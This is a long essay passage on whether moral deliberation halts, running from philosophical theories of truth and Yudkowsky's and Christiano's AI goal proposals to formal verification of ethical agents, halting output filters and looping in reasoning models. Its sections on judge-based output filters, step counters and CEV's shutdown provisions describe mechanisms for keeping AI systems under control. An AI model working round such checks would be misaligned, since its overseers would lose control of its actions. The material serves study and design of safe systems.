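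It is also unclear how well the comparison fits. A General Turing Machine solves a problem only if it settles on the correct answer, and the history of philosophy is weak evidence about whether philosophical inquiry does the same. Several readers of *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* pointed out that people stop calling a question philosophical once they have a definite answer, as happened with much of physics and logic. Long disagreement over the questions that remain therefore doesn't show that philosophical inquiry never settles anything. On the other hand, Dai's main example of progress is the theory of probability and rational choice, and he thinks that some of its central rules, reached after centuries of work, are probably wrong or incomplete.

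### Truth as what survives inquiry

Dai's comparison assumes there is a correct answer for the inquiry to reach. Some philosophers instead define the correct answer in terms of the inquiry itself. In his 1878 essay "How to Make Our Ideas Clear", Charles Sanders Peirce identified truth with the opinion on which all investigators are destined to agree in the end. Crispin Wright gave a more precise version for individual claims in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992). A claim is "superassertible" if people have, or could get, a justification for it that would survive any further scrutiny and any improvement in their information. Wright thought that truth might be nothing more than superassertibility in areas such as morality and comedy.

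On this account, "slavery is wrong" can be true now, even though people will never finish examining it. The claim is true if some justification for it, perhaps one we already have, would survive all later inquiry. No finite amount of inquiry can guarantee that a justification will survive, since the next argument might defeat it. Defeating one justification doesn't refute the claim either, because somebody may find a better one later. The legislator was in a better position, since finding a single conflict would have settled her question.

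If the arguments over a moral claim go back and forth forever, neither the claim nor its denial is superassertible, and the question has no true answer. That may be acceptable when the question is whether misleading someone is as bad as lying to them. It is much harder to accept when the question is whether torture is wrong, because torture seems wrong whatever happens in a debate about it.

The definition may also give too many answers, including contradictory ones. Suppose Ana can read either of two libraries first. One order leaves her permanently justified in believing that eating meat is wrong, and the other leaves her permanently justified in believing that it isn't. Both beliefs then satisfy the definition. A defender can avoid this by assuming that inquirers can always combine what they have learned, and that the order in which they learned it doesn't affect the verdicts it supports.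 This is plausible for a detective who hears two witnesses, but a commenter on Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) doubts it for ethics, because everything you learn changes you and frames everything you learn later, even if you have a perfect memory.

Defenders also have to say which changes count as improvements. In a thought experiment from the same discussion, a man tries to find the prime factors of an enormous number. He finds two small factors, gets a hint that reveals a third, and then meets a hypnotist who convinces him that the answer is 2 × 2. If the hypnosis lasts, his opinion has converged on a wrong answer. Another commenter replied that a number has its factors whatever anybody believes, whereas the right process of reflection might create a person's values rather than discover them.

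Even if that is so, somebody has to distinguish the right process from hypnosis. We can check prime factors by multiplying them, but it is harder to say whether a religious conversion, a moving film or ten years among political activists improves a person's moral judgement. People who disagree about that may never agree on what counts as surviving further inquiry.

### What humanity would want if it knew more

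Two proposals for advanced AI would define a machine's goal by an inquiry of this kind. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) argued that a very powerful AI should act on what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured together for longer. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Although Fred decides to take box A, his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B.

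It takes one fact to get from Fred's decision to his volition. Getting from people's present moral views to the ones they would hold after ages of reflection takes far more, and the reflection might never reach a single result. Yudkowsky considers several ways in which this could happen:

- *The outcome is unpredictable.* He calls this "spread", and it includes results that are random or too expensive to compute. The AI should then leave options open and wait for people to decide.
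- *A person's wishes defeat one another.* His example of this "muddle" is somebody who would refuse a banana if he had one and demand one if he didn't. A person whose views went round in a circle forever would presumably count as muddled too. Muddled wishes carry less weight.
- *People disagree.* The AI acts where many people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly, and a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference of 60%. Preventing something requires less agreement than bringing it about.

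He also trusts conclusions less when people today could not understand them. If our distant descendants would probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't grasp, the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, though it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

When the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the young AI must set the problem aside and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess. Yudkowsky wants any failure to be visible and safe. In effect, he adds "no verdict" to the possible outputs, so the AI can finish even if the deliberation it is predicting would never end.

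This works only if the AI recognises chaos when it occurs. It could simulate several continuations of the debate for a while and compare them. If they disagree only because they need more time, the AI stops unnecessarily and misses an opportunity, but does no further damage. The more dangerous error is to act on a result because all the continuations agree, when a longer simulation would have reversed it. Schmidhuber's theorem implies that no general test for convergence can exclude both errors.

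Yudkowsky first presented the rules about agreement as part of the AI's starting procedure, but later in the same essay he decided that they might make it too hard for people to replace a bad procedure with a better one. The AI would instead use the starting procedure mainly to work out which procedure people would want in its place. It could then use the new procedure to answer the same question again. Yudkowsky acknowledges that different acceptable starting points might lead to different stable results. He also mentions an unsolved risk of infinite recursion, because the AI has to predict the future to decide what to do, but the future depends on what it decides.

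The proposal also has an escape hatch. If people's extrapolated wishes are that nobody should act on their extrapolated wishes, the AI shuts down or replaces itself with something they would prefer. This protects people from a goal they would reject on reflection. It offers less protection if the AI extrapolates badly, because the same faulty extrapolation determines whether the AI shuts down or replaces itself. Yudkowsky's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends the goal only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated targets.

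### A goal defined by centuries of thought

Christiano (2012) tried to state such a goal precisely in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as whatever a person would value under ideal conditions. As the blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises Christiano's version, we make a mathematical model of one human brain and describe an environment in which it spends centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI's goal is whatever utility function, or numerical ranking of outcomes, that brain comes up with.

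The post compares this to defining n as the number of primes below 2^(2^100). Nobody could count them, but n is a definite number, because a program that checked every candidate would eventually finish. The comparison holds for the reflecting brain only if its deliberation also ends.

If the AI's goal is the first utility function that the brain declares final, a brain that never declares one leaves the AI without a goal. We could instead stop the simulation after 500 simulated years and use the brain's latest answer. The AI then has a goal whenever the brain has written something down. But if the brain switches between two answers every ten years, the AI's goal depends on whether we chose 500 years or 510. We could also define the goal as the answer the brain would eventually settle on, but a brain that cycles has no such answer. Using one brain avoids disagreement between people, but somebody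 has to choose whose brain to use.

An AI might be able to work out the result without running the simulation. Mathematicians can estimate how common primes are in that range without checking each number, because the prime number theorem implies that roughly one in 9 × 10²⁹ is prime. But they have no comparable theorem about what a person would think after spending five centuries alone studying moral philosophy.

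Christiano claimed that his formalisation was, as far as he knew, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate way to control AI. The long period of reflection gives the simulated person time to notice early mistakes, but also time to go mad or talk herself into something monstrous. More time does not by itself make her more likely to notice her mistakes than to go wrong in these ways.

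### Who would declare the long reflection over?

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have suggested that humanity should do its own reflecting. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argues that people should first protect themselves from catastrophes that could end civilisation, and then spend a long period, the "long reflection", working out what kind of future is worth having before doing anything irreversible.

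In the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord says that the period should ideally last thousands of years. He puts the upper limit at millions, after which humanity would lose an appreciable fraction of its future to the delay. Ordinary technology and politics would continue, and people would postpone only radical steps, such as building a superintelligent AI or spreading through the galaxy, until they were sure that a step carried little risk, found a safer version, or concluded that the risk was unavoidable. He does not want a formal structure for the process, partly because the moral progress of the last three thousand years didn't need one, and partly because such a structure might trap people in a mistake.

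On Ord's view, people would decide about one radical step at a time, so nobody would have to announce that the whole reflection is over. But somebody would still have to decide which steps are radical, whether the risk of each is low enough, and how to stop anyone who refuses to wait. A decision to build a superintelligence might also end the reflection in practice.

Dai has less confidence in the people who would make these decisions. He proposes a "long self-correction" instead, because he thinks humans need to fix their own flaws as well as think for longer. The flaws he lists include a weakness for plausible arguments, the pursuit of status in moral debate, and overestimating our competence in philosophy. Overconfident people will tend to think they have reflected enough when they haven't. Dai warns that humanity might end the process early for this reason, or drift towards a wrong answer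 and never return from it.

Ord replies that such traps would probably develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. He also believes that, with the traps removed and enough time, "we should get there". He cites the moral progress of the past three thousand years, which Dai also finds encouraging, though mysterious. Another commenter suggests that this progress happened because technology made decent behaviour easier and more rewarding, and points to the treatment of animals as a sign that people's values have changed little. If that is right, a change in incentives could reverse the trend, and past progress is weak evidence of where another thousand years of reflection would lead.

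Agreement may not be a reliable signal to stop. A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and checking whether they keep accepting one another's answers and those of protected groups of human thinkers. Dai replied that the models might all fail on a class of problems that nobody had thought to test. Reviewers can also produce agreement by rejecting dissenting answers. A Forethought podcast episode describes the risk that people could lock in something mediocre by selecting against AI moral reasoning that strikes them as "weird".

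In its interview with Dai, the research organisation Forethought asked whether a good future needs philosophical convergence at all, or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. Institutions can help people live with some disagreements. A country can protect both vegetarians and butchers, for example, without settling who is right. But the law must also specify how butchers may treat animals, and a law that keeps the dispute peaceful may still be a disaster for the animals. The designers of an institution therefore have to decide whose interests it must protect, even if they can avoid taking sides on many other questions.

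### Acting before the answer settles

People have to act while they reflect, and success in the limit does not guarantee that they act well in the meantime. The harm is limited if mistakes are small and people can recover from them. Suppose an inquiry gives wrong advice on k days and right advice on every other day, and following wrong advice for a day does at most c units of harm. The total harm is then at most kc, and the average harm per day over n days is at most kc/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. This holds for any finite k, although nobody can find out k in advance.

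The calculation is not reassuring if a single mistake can be permanent. One commenter describes a teenager who decides to become a doctor because her parents would be proud, trains for ten years and discovers that she hates the job. She has lost ten years but can still change careers. If humanity converts every star system into a device for producing pleasure and that turns out not to be what it wanted, there may be nobody left to change course, even if one more day of inquiry would have corrected the mistake.

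For this reason, Dai recommends protecting the process itself. He argues that if a mysterious machine were our only means of solving important problems and we couldn't copy it, we would surround it with layers of protection. As possible protections for philosophy, he mentions worldwide coordination to halt technological progress, or AI systems that take their final goals from simulated people living in a safe virtual environment.

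Protection also has drawbacks. An authority powerful enough to prevent every irreversible step could also prevent people from correcting the authority. Waiting can also do irreversible harm, since people who die of a disease during the delay don't benefit from a later cure. Ord's version reduces this harm by delaying only radical steps, but the technology that would have saved them might be a radical one.

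One commenter suggests starting with changes that almost everybody accepts, such as ending poverty or replacing factory-farmed meat with plant-based food that tastes just as good. This seems sensible, because many moral views would support such changes. The commenter also considers using the values of people in 2026 as a permanent limit on later changes, but admits that an earlier civilisation with the same idea might have permanently required wives to obey their husbands.

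## How are moral reasoners made to stop, and when is stopping justified?

A robot that finds someone trapped in a burning building may have ten seconds to decide what to do, while philosophers can debate a question for centuries. To make the robot stop deliberating, its designers can prove that its reasoning will end on its own, or they can cut the reasoning off. Each method has drawbacks, and even when the robot stops on time, there must still be a reason for it to stop at that point rather than think a little longer.

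### Running out of options

A common way to prove that a loop ends is to find a whole number that falls on every round and cannot fall below zero, such as the number of rules left on the ten-rule checklist. Fractions don't work because they can shrink forever without reaching zero, as when a judge halves her remaining doubt every day.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, describe a program called Ethan that almost has such a measure. Ethan controls an unmanned aircraft and normally follows the Rules of the Air. If it has no plan, or its plan fails, it gets new ones from a separate planner. The planner labels each plan with the ethical concerns it might violate, and Ethan chooses the plan whose worst violation is least serious. In one example, another aircraft approaches head-on. Ethan turns right, as the rules require, but the other aircraft keeps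 coming. The planner then offers a left turn, an emergency landing and a return to base. Ethan tries the left turn, which breaks only a rule of the air, and when that fails, it returns to base.

Ethan never repeats a plan while pursuing the same goal, so each attempt leaves one fewer plan to try. But the planner can add more plans when the list is empty. A designer could fix this by allowing only three requests to the planner. The list could then be refilled at most three times, so the attempts must end if every list from the planner is finite.

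The drawback is that Ethan gives up options. A right turn may have failed only because the other pilot happened to turn the same way, and a second one might have worked.

### Checking every state of a small model

A designer can also describe a system as a finite model and use a program called a model checker to test whether a statement holds in every state the model can reach. If it doesn't, the checker produces a counterexample. The checker is guaranteed to finish because the model has finitely many states, even if the system itself is meant to run forever.

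Sensors deliver an enormous variety of data, so the designer first reduces the data to a few beliefs. Dennis (2023), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, gives the example of a robot with beliefs about whether there is an obstacle and whether there is a path. The checker then needs to consider only four combinations, whatever the camera shows.

For the head-on encounter, Dennis and colleagues let the other aircraft appear or disappear at any point and let each plan succeed or fail. They proved that whenever Ethan's chosen plan violates a concern, every other untried plan violates one at least as serious. The model had 54 states, and each property took between 21 and 25 seconds to check. Larger models quickly become hard to check. With four concerns, a plan can violate any of 16 combinations, so a checker that considers every possibility has 4,096 cases for three plans and more than a million for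 five. Dennis and colleagues leave open how well their approach scales.

The proof in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) shows only that the agent chooses the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the planner misses a better plan, or fails to detect that a field is full of people, the check will still succeed.

The ranking of concerns can also be wrong. In another of Ethan's examples, the aircraft's brakes fail on a runway. It can turn left into some runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue towards a manned aircraft. It turns left. But the printed program reverses the ranks, making damage to the unmanned aircraft the most serious violation and a collision with the manned one the least serious. This is presumably a slip, because the accompanying text gives the sensible order. Under the article's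 own definition, an agent with the printed ranks would drive straight on. A designer's check would succeed if she copied it from the printed list, but would produce a counterexample if she wrote it independently, using the intended order.

Researchers have since extended model checking to other moral systems. *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (Ghosh and Smith, 2025) applies it to a model built from obligations, permissions and prohibitions. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues checked a smart home in every possible sequence of the situations they had defined. They proved that whenever the system believes there is a fire, it eventually tries to evacuate the house.

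### Time limits, interim answers and referral

If nobody can find a shrinking measure or a small enough model, designers can set a step budget, so that the program stops after, say, a million steps. This requires a separate timer that can interrupt the program mid-round, because a single round might never end and the program would then never reach a counter it checks only between rounds. The timer guarantees halting, and designers don't need to understand the reasoning to use it. But the program may stop without an answer, even if it would have found one a second later.

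An anytime algorithm reduces that loss by always keeping a usable answer:

```
best = default action
until time runs out:
  look for another plan
  if it seems better than best, make it the new best
do best
```

Zilberstein (1996), in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, surveys how to control systems made of several anytime algorithms, for problems where computing the best answer is infeasible or not worth the resources. For example, a robot with ten seconds has to divide them between looking at the scene and planning what to do, and a careful plan based on a hasty look may be worse than a hasty plan based on a careful look.

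Some methods produce an answer only at the end and must be given a time limit in advance. Designers can still use them when the deadline is unknown, by running them for one second, then two, then four, and so on. If a robot's deadline comes after ten seconds, the runs of one, two and four seconds have finished, so it has the plan from the four-second run. Once the first run has finished, the last completed run always accounts for more than a quarter of the time elapsed. The answer's estimated quality never falls, because the robot keeps the best plan so far, but the estimate may be wrong, and a plan that looks best after four seconds may look terrible after twelve.

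A machine can also refer the question to a person. This guarantees that the machine stops deliberating, but the operator may be asleep or busy with another robot, so the designers have to limit how long the machine waits and specify what it does after that. Designers can also ask people about their values in advance, but Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, point out that some dilemmas have no agreed solution, and argue that eliciting values from the people affected isn't enough to guarantee that a system is correct.

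### The default action decides the hard cases

Suppose a rescue robot finds Ana trapped under a beam. The ceiling will fall and kill her in ten seconds. Lifting the beam will free her, but it may bring rubble down on Ben, who lies unconscious nearby. The robot may lift the beam only if the risk to Ben is below 5%. The true risk is 2%, but the robot needs twelve seconds to work this out. After four seconds, it has a rough estimate of 4%.

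| What the robot does when time runs out | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | Ana dies |
| Lifts the beam | Ana lives, with a 2% risk to Ben |
| Waits for an operator, who needs fifteen seconds | Ana dies before the operator answers |
| Follows its rough estimate | It lifts the beam, and Ana lives |

All four robots have the same moral rule and the same information. They differ only in their default action, which determines whether Ana lives. If the true risk to Ben were 40%, the rule would require doing nothing, and the robot that lifts the beam by default would violate it.

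A robot usually takes longest over cases in which the considerations are closely balanced. Even if it runs out of time in only one case in twenty, the default may settle most of the hard cases and leave the moral theory with the easy ones, so designers should choose the default as carefully as the theory. They can take months over this, and can specify different defaults for situations that the robot recognises quickly.

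For the aircraft with failed brakes, "do nothing" means rolling on towards the manned aircraft, so this tempting default is less neutral than it seems. The smart home also does nothing if its ethical reasoner finds no permissible action. Dennis and colleagues prove that the reasoner has approved every action the home performs, except for "do nothing", which needs no approval.

Dennis describes a version of the smart home that would not evacuate people in a fire. It gave safety a score of 10 and leaving the house a score of −1, since people generally prefer to stay at home. It also followed a principle that forbids intending anything bad, even for the sake of a greater good. Because people become safe by leaving, the home would, on the natural reading, have to intend something with a negative score to evacuate them. It would therefore default to doing nothing and leave them in the burning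 house. The version that passed the evacuation check sets the score for leaving to zero when there is a fire.

### A proposal to build machines that halt

Melo and colleagues argued in their 2024 preprint that designers should build halting into any AI system they want to align with human values. The published version, by Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, adds a formula for penalising delay. The main design has three parts:

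- *A judge function.* J(i, o) is true if output o is acceptable as a response to input i, and false otherwise.
- *An output filter.* If the judge approves the model's output, the filter releases it. If not, the filter replaces it with a "dummy" output that the judge does approve.
- *A step counter.* After a set number of steps, the counter forces the system into a final state that it can't leave.

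The counter is necessary because the judge can't evaluate an output that never arrives. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always halts, but an agent that runs the network repeatedly until it produces a stop signal may run forever.

The filter checks each output as it arrives, like a runtime monitor, so nobody has to prove anything about how the model reasons. If the model and the judge both halt, the filter releases only outputs the judge has approved, however long the input is.

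The dummy output is a default action, though, and raises the same problems. "I can't help with that" may be acceptable when somebody asks for a poem, but not when they report chest pain. Melo and colleagues assume that the judge approves at least one output for every input. The filter could then find one by trying all possible outputs in order, but the search might take far too long. The assumption fails if a judge disapproves both of endangering Ben and of leaving Ana, because the filter then has nothing to release.

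Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. They also accept that halting does not make a system aligned, but they claim it makes alignment decidable, so people can at least check for it.

### Does halting make other properties decidable?

According to Melo and colleagues, guaranteed halting "also ensures the decidability of other non-trivial properties". This is true if there are finitely many possible inputs. If every input is exactly L bits long, a checker can run the system on all 2^L inputs and have the judge evaluate each output. The check must end, but it may take a very long time. Melo and colleagues suggest 2^80 as an example of a tractable limit, but a computer performing a billion checks per second would need about 38 million years to complete that many.

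When inputs can have any length, a guarantee that software halts does not ensure that an algorithm can check whether it is harmless. The railway software in Englert's Proposition 10 always halts quickly, but no algorithm can tell in every case whether it is harmless.

The step counter can make the claim true if its limit is the same for every input. A Turing machine that always stops within T steps can read at most the first T symbols of its input, so a checker needs to consider only finitely many beginnings. The judge must also have a fixed limit, since its result might otherwise depend on later symbols. A fixed limit is a much stronger requirement than halting on every input. A medical program with such a limit could not read anything past a certain page of a patient's file.

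People can also verify a system that doesn't halt. The smart home is meant to run for as long as anyone lives there, but a model checker could verify it because the model of the home has finitely many states. As with van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's robots, only its individual decisions have to end.

Knowing that a system is finite helps a checker only if the system's size is also fixed. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) applies Boris Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can tell, for every first-order sentence, whether it is true in all finite models. He concludes that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive AI system for every finite hardware configuration. A checker can examine a machine with ten states and then one with a thousand, but it can never finish examining every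 size.

The penalty for delay in the 2025 version works differently from the counter. A system that reaches result s at time t gets the utility R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for the result and C(t) is a penalty that keeps growing and eventually exceeds every possible reward. For example, if no result is worth more than 100 and the penalty after t seconds is e^(0.1t), the penalty passes 100 after about 46 seconds, and no later result could justify the time.

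This gives the system a reason to halt but does not guarantee that it will, although Melo and colleagues think it does. A system that has learned its behaviour from examples may pursue its utility badly and keep running, whereas a counter would stop it. The formula also requires an upper limit on rewards, because otherwise no penalty could exceed them all.

### How long is it worth deliberating?

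The idea behind the penalty, that a reasoner gives up time to get a better decision, is much older. In 1968, the statistician I. J. Good proposed it for chess programs, and he later used the term "Type II rationality" for taking the time and effort of deliberation into account in the best possible way. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a general theory around 1990. They valued a computation by how much it should improve the eventual decision, minus the value of the time and other resources it uses. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes this as asking "how should I decide what to do?" instead of "what should I do?". *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies the theory to software agents that operate other programs through their windows and buttons, and that may spend time gathering evidence and checking results.

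The theory gives a simple limit on how long deliberation can be worthwhile. Suppose a doctor can give a patient a standard treatment worth 50 or a new one that is equally likely to be worth 30 or 70. She can run tests first, but each test delays the treatment and reduces its value to the patient by 0.5.

1. If she chooses now, she can expect 50 from either treatment.
2. If she knew everything, she would choose the new treatment when it was worth 70 and the standard one otherwise. On average she would get ½ × 70 + ½ × 50 = 60. Perfect information would therefore add V = 10.
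3. No series of tests can tell her more than perfect information would. If she takes N tests on average, at a cost of c each, she can expect at most 60 − cN.
4. If her testing plan is at least as good as choosing now, then 60 − cN must be at least 50. So N is at most 10/c, which is V/c.

With c = 0.5, she should take at most 20 tests on average. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) prove this bound for the best possible policy, and the argument above extends it to every policy at least as good as stopping now. They also show that the best policy stops with probability one, since a policy with an infinite average number of steps would have an infinite average cost.

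The limit applies to the average, so a particular deliberation may take longer. Suppose one drug works half the time, and another is equally likely to work one time in three or two times in three. If a researcher can simulate the second drug cheaply enough, it is worth continuing until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. Whenever the counts are equal, she is back where she started, and two more simulations will leave them equal again with probability 2 × ⅔ × ⅓ = 4/9. (Hay and colleagues give 1/3, which seems to be an error.) She needs 3.6 simulations on average, but no number is certain to be enough. After a long run of balanced results, she may have spent more than the decision was worth, but it is still reasonable to continue because she can't recover that money by stopping.

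A robot with a deadline therefore needs a step budget as well as the bound on the average number of steps. Without a budget, the bound still limits the risk of a very long delay. If the doctor takes at most 20 tests on average, the chance that she takes 200 or more is at most 10%. Some settings also have a firm maximum. Suppose a reasoner compares an option with a known chance of success to one whose chance could be anything from 0 to 1, and a success is worth 1. Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy then takes at most 1/(4c) − 3 steps, which is 22 for c = 0.01.

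The value of the next step is often hard to work out, so programs use shortcuts. One is to stop when no single further step would be worth the effort. Programs that do this tend to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one step. For example, a judge might change their mind after hearing two more witnesses but not after hearing only one. Hay and colleagues developed better estimates of a step's value and tried them in a Go-playing program. The program stopped simulating when further simulations seemed worth too little, and saved the unused ones for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against the standard version.

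### When the limit disappears

The bound depends on V being finite and c being greater than zero. Suppose somebody believes that the wrong choice may lead to eternal torment, and gives this outcome an infinitely negative value. Any step with even a tiny chance of preventing the mistake is then worth any finite sacrifice, so she always has reason to take another step and might deliberate until she dies without choosing. Designers can avoid this by capping the stakes or imposing a deadline, though either may seem arbitrary to somebody who believes in such outcomes.

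If thinking uses up none of the possible gain, V/c is also infinite. Even if every step uses up some of it, the number of steps can be unlimited when the amount keeps shrinking. If the first step uses up 0.5, the second 0.25, the third 0.125 and so on, the total never reaches 1, so the doctor could run any number of tests without using up the 10 she might gain.

Moral deliberation usually has some downside, which may fall on people other than those deliberating. Patients may die while an ethics committee spends two years on a new drug. If the committee counts only the afternoons its members give up, it sets c far too low and deliberates far too long. However, large stakes can justify very long delays. Suppose that perfect moral knowledge would add a tenth to the value of humanity's whole future, and that each year of delay loses a billionth of that value. The limit is then 100 million years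 on average, longer than the few million that Toby Ord was prepared to consider for the long reflection. These numbers are guesses, and the limit is ten times shorter if the yearly loss is ten times higher.

V also depends on what the reasoner already believes. Someone who is certain that the suffering of foreigners doesn't matter will calculate that further reflection on the question has no value and stop at once. The bound, like the score for reflective equilibrium, gives a critic no reason to distrust that certainty.

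### Deciding how long to decide

The doctor has to spend time estimating V and c, and she might wonder how much time to spend on that. Deciding this also takes time, and she could wonder how much to spend on it too. If she must settle each question before starting on the one below it, she can never start, because there is always a higher question to settle first.

The economist Barton Lipman and the philosopher Holly Smith both wrote about this regress in 1991. Lipman showed that, under certain conditions, the series of decisions about how to decide reaches a point where the agent's options already include every way of choosing among them, so another level adds nothing. This makes it coherent to say that an agent with limited reasoning chooses in the best way, all levels considered, but it doesn't give a robot with ten seconds to decide a way to find that choice.

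The V/c bound also covers steps spent deciding how to decide, provided each uses up at least c, because its derivation doesn't depend on what the steps are about. The doctor's plan can be better than choosing immediately only if she takes at most 20 steps on average, counting those at every level. She therefore has good reason to end the regress early, even if she can't work out the best place to do so.

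In practice, people stop deliberating by following a rule that they don't examine each time. A hospital might tell its doctors to order no more than three tests before treating a suspected stroke. Someone may have justified this rule years ago, or can justify it later, so the doctor doesn't have to do so while her patient waits. Designers can likewise calculate a stopping policy once and install it in a thousand robots. They still have to decide how long to work on the policy, but they can do so without a ten-second deadline.

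In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon suggested that an agent should "satisfice", which means choosing the first option that is good enough, without estimating what further search would bring. The search ends if the agent reaches an acceptable option, but it may run forever if there are endless options and none is acceptable. Designers can prevent this by lowering the standard as the search goes on. If a robot demands a score of 80 at first and lowers this by 5 after each rejected plan, it will accept any plan with a score of zero or more after at most 16 rejections.

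Critics reply that the agent now has to decide what counts as good enough, which restarts the regress. The agent need not decide this during the emergency, since a law, a professional code or the robot's designers can set the standard in advance. But the standard can still be bad. A robot that accepts the first plan that saves somebody could rescue Ana and leave Ben behind, even if one more second of planning would have found a way to save both. Ben's family could fairly complain that the robot should have taken that second. The designers can look for such cases before sending the robot into a burning building by testing different stopping rules on records of past rescues and comparing how many people each rule would have saved.

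## Do language models stop when they reason about moral questions?

In practice, a language model's answer to a moral question always ends, because the systems that run these models limit its length. Whether it would end without a limit depends on how the system picks each word.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, it passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The number of steps depends on the length of the text but not on its subject, so a token about torture takes no more computation than a token about pasta. A whole answer comes from a loop:

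```
repeat:
  compute a probability for every possible next token
  pick one token and add it to the text
until the token is the end token, or the text reaches its limit
```

The end token marks the end of the text. Each round of the loop halts, but without the limit, nothing guarantees that the model will ever produce the end token, so Melo and colleagues want a counter that forces a stop. Reasoning models use the same loop to write out their working, often at great length, before they answer.

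### The chance of running on

Suppose the end token always has a probability of at least 0.001, and the program picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. The chance that the text is still going after n tokens is at most 0.999ⁿ, which is about one in 22,000 for n = 10,000. The average length is at most 1,000 tokens. The chance that the text never ends is zero, but it is not guaranteed to end within any particular number of tokens.

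*Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) proves that if a model's internal values stay within fixed bounds, the end token's probability never falls below some positive number ξ, so the chance of going past t tokens is at most (1 − ξ)ᵗ. But ξ may be tiny. If it is one in a billion, the bound allows an average length of a billion tokens.

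The guarantee fails if the program doesn't choose from all the tokens. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. If "however" has a probability of 0.5 at every step and the end token has 0.001, the program writes "however" forever. Other methods discard unlikely tokens and pick at random from the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.95. Either method can discard the end token every time. Welleck and colleagues built a model whose output is certain to end if the program samples from all the tokens, but never ends if the program excludes only the least likely one.

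They also found the problem in working models. With greedy decoding, a small version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 reached a 500-token limit in about 38% of its continuations of Wikipedia passages. A modified version, in which the end token's probability rises with every step, always stopped in time but was worse at predicting text. A simpler remedy for the sampling methods is never to discard the end token.

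### Reasoning that goes in circles

Reasoning models have made the problem prominent again. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine openly available models on the 2024 and 2025 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest. They collected 20 answers to each problem at each of six temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, and at zero the model always chooses the most likely one (greedy decoding). They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 units of text (a 30-gram) at least 20 times.

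Every model looped at low temperatures. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its answers, and one with 32 billion looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained to imitate the larger model QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its answers, while QwQ-32B looped in only 4%. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% to the easiest.

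Pipis and colleagues trace many loops to imperfect learning. For example, a teacher might take the correct next step in a proof 70% of the time and restate a known fact 30% of the time. A student that hasn't learned which of ten possible steps is correct will divide the 70% among them, giving each 7%. Restating the fact is then the most likely choice, at 30%. With greedy decoding, the student restates it, faces the same choice and restates it again. Higher temperatures remove most loops, but the weaker models' answers are still longer than their teacher's.

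These figures come from mathematics, and there seems to be no comparable count for moral questions. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) also studied only arithmetic and recursive tasks, but it found that the reasoning began to repeat ideas before it repeated any text. This may matter for ethics, because the test for repeated 30-grams would not detect a model that kept alternating between honesty and kindness in new words each time.

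Language models seem especially likely to keep reasoning when a moral question asks whether any objection exists or leaves out relevant facts. The developers' report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes "runaway loops" in which a model can't establish a negative result even after an exhaustive search, so it reopens a settled conclusion and starts again. "Is there any moral objection to this?" invites the same behaviour, since a model that has found no objection can always look for one more. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that quickly detect that a question lacks a necessary premise, but then speculate at length about what the user meant. People who ask for moral advice often leave out relevant facts.

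### Token budgets, effort settings and agents

Developers offer different controls over a model's reasoning. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's interface accepted a maximum number of reasoning tokens, while OpenAI and Google offered levels of effort or thinking. The company hosting the DeepSeek and Qwen models that Madur tested offered only an on/off switch. Anthropic has since recommended a setting in which the model adapts the amount of reasoning to a chosen level of effort.

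A token budget limits the number of steps, so it guarantees that the reasoning stops. An effort level only influences how much a model tends to write, so a guarantee also requires a hard limit. Neither makes a model reason for as long as it could. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of calls at low effort, and it typically used seven tokens when given a budget of about 8,000.

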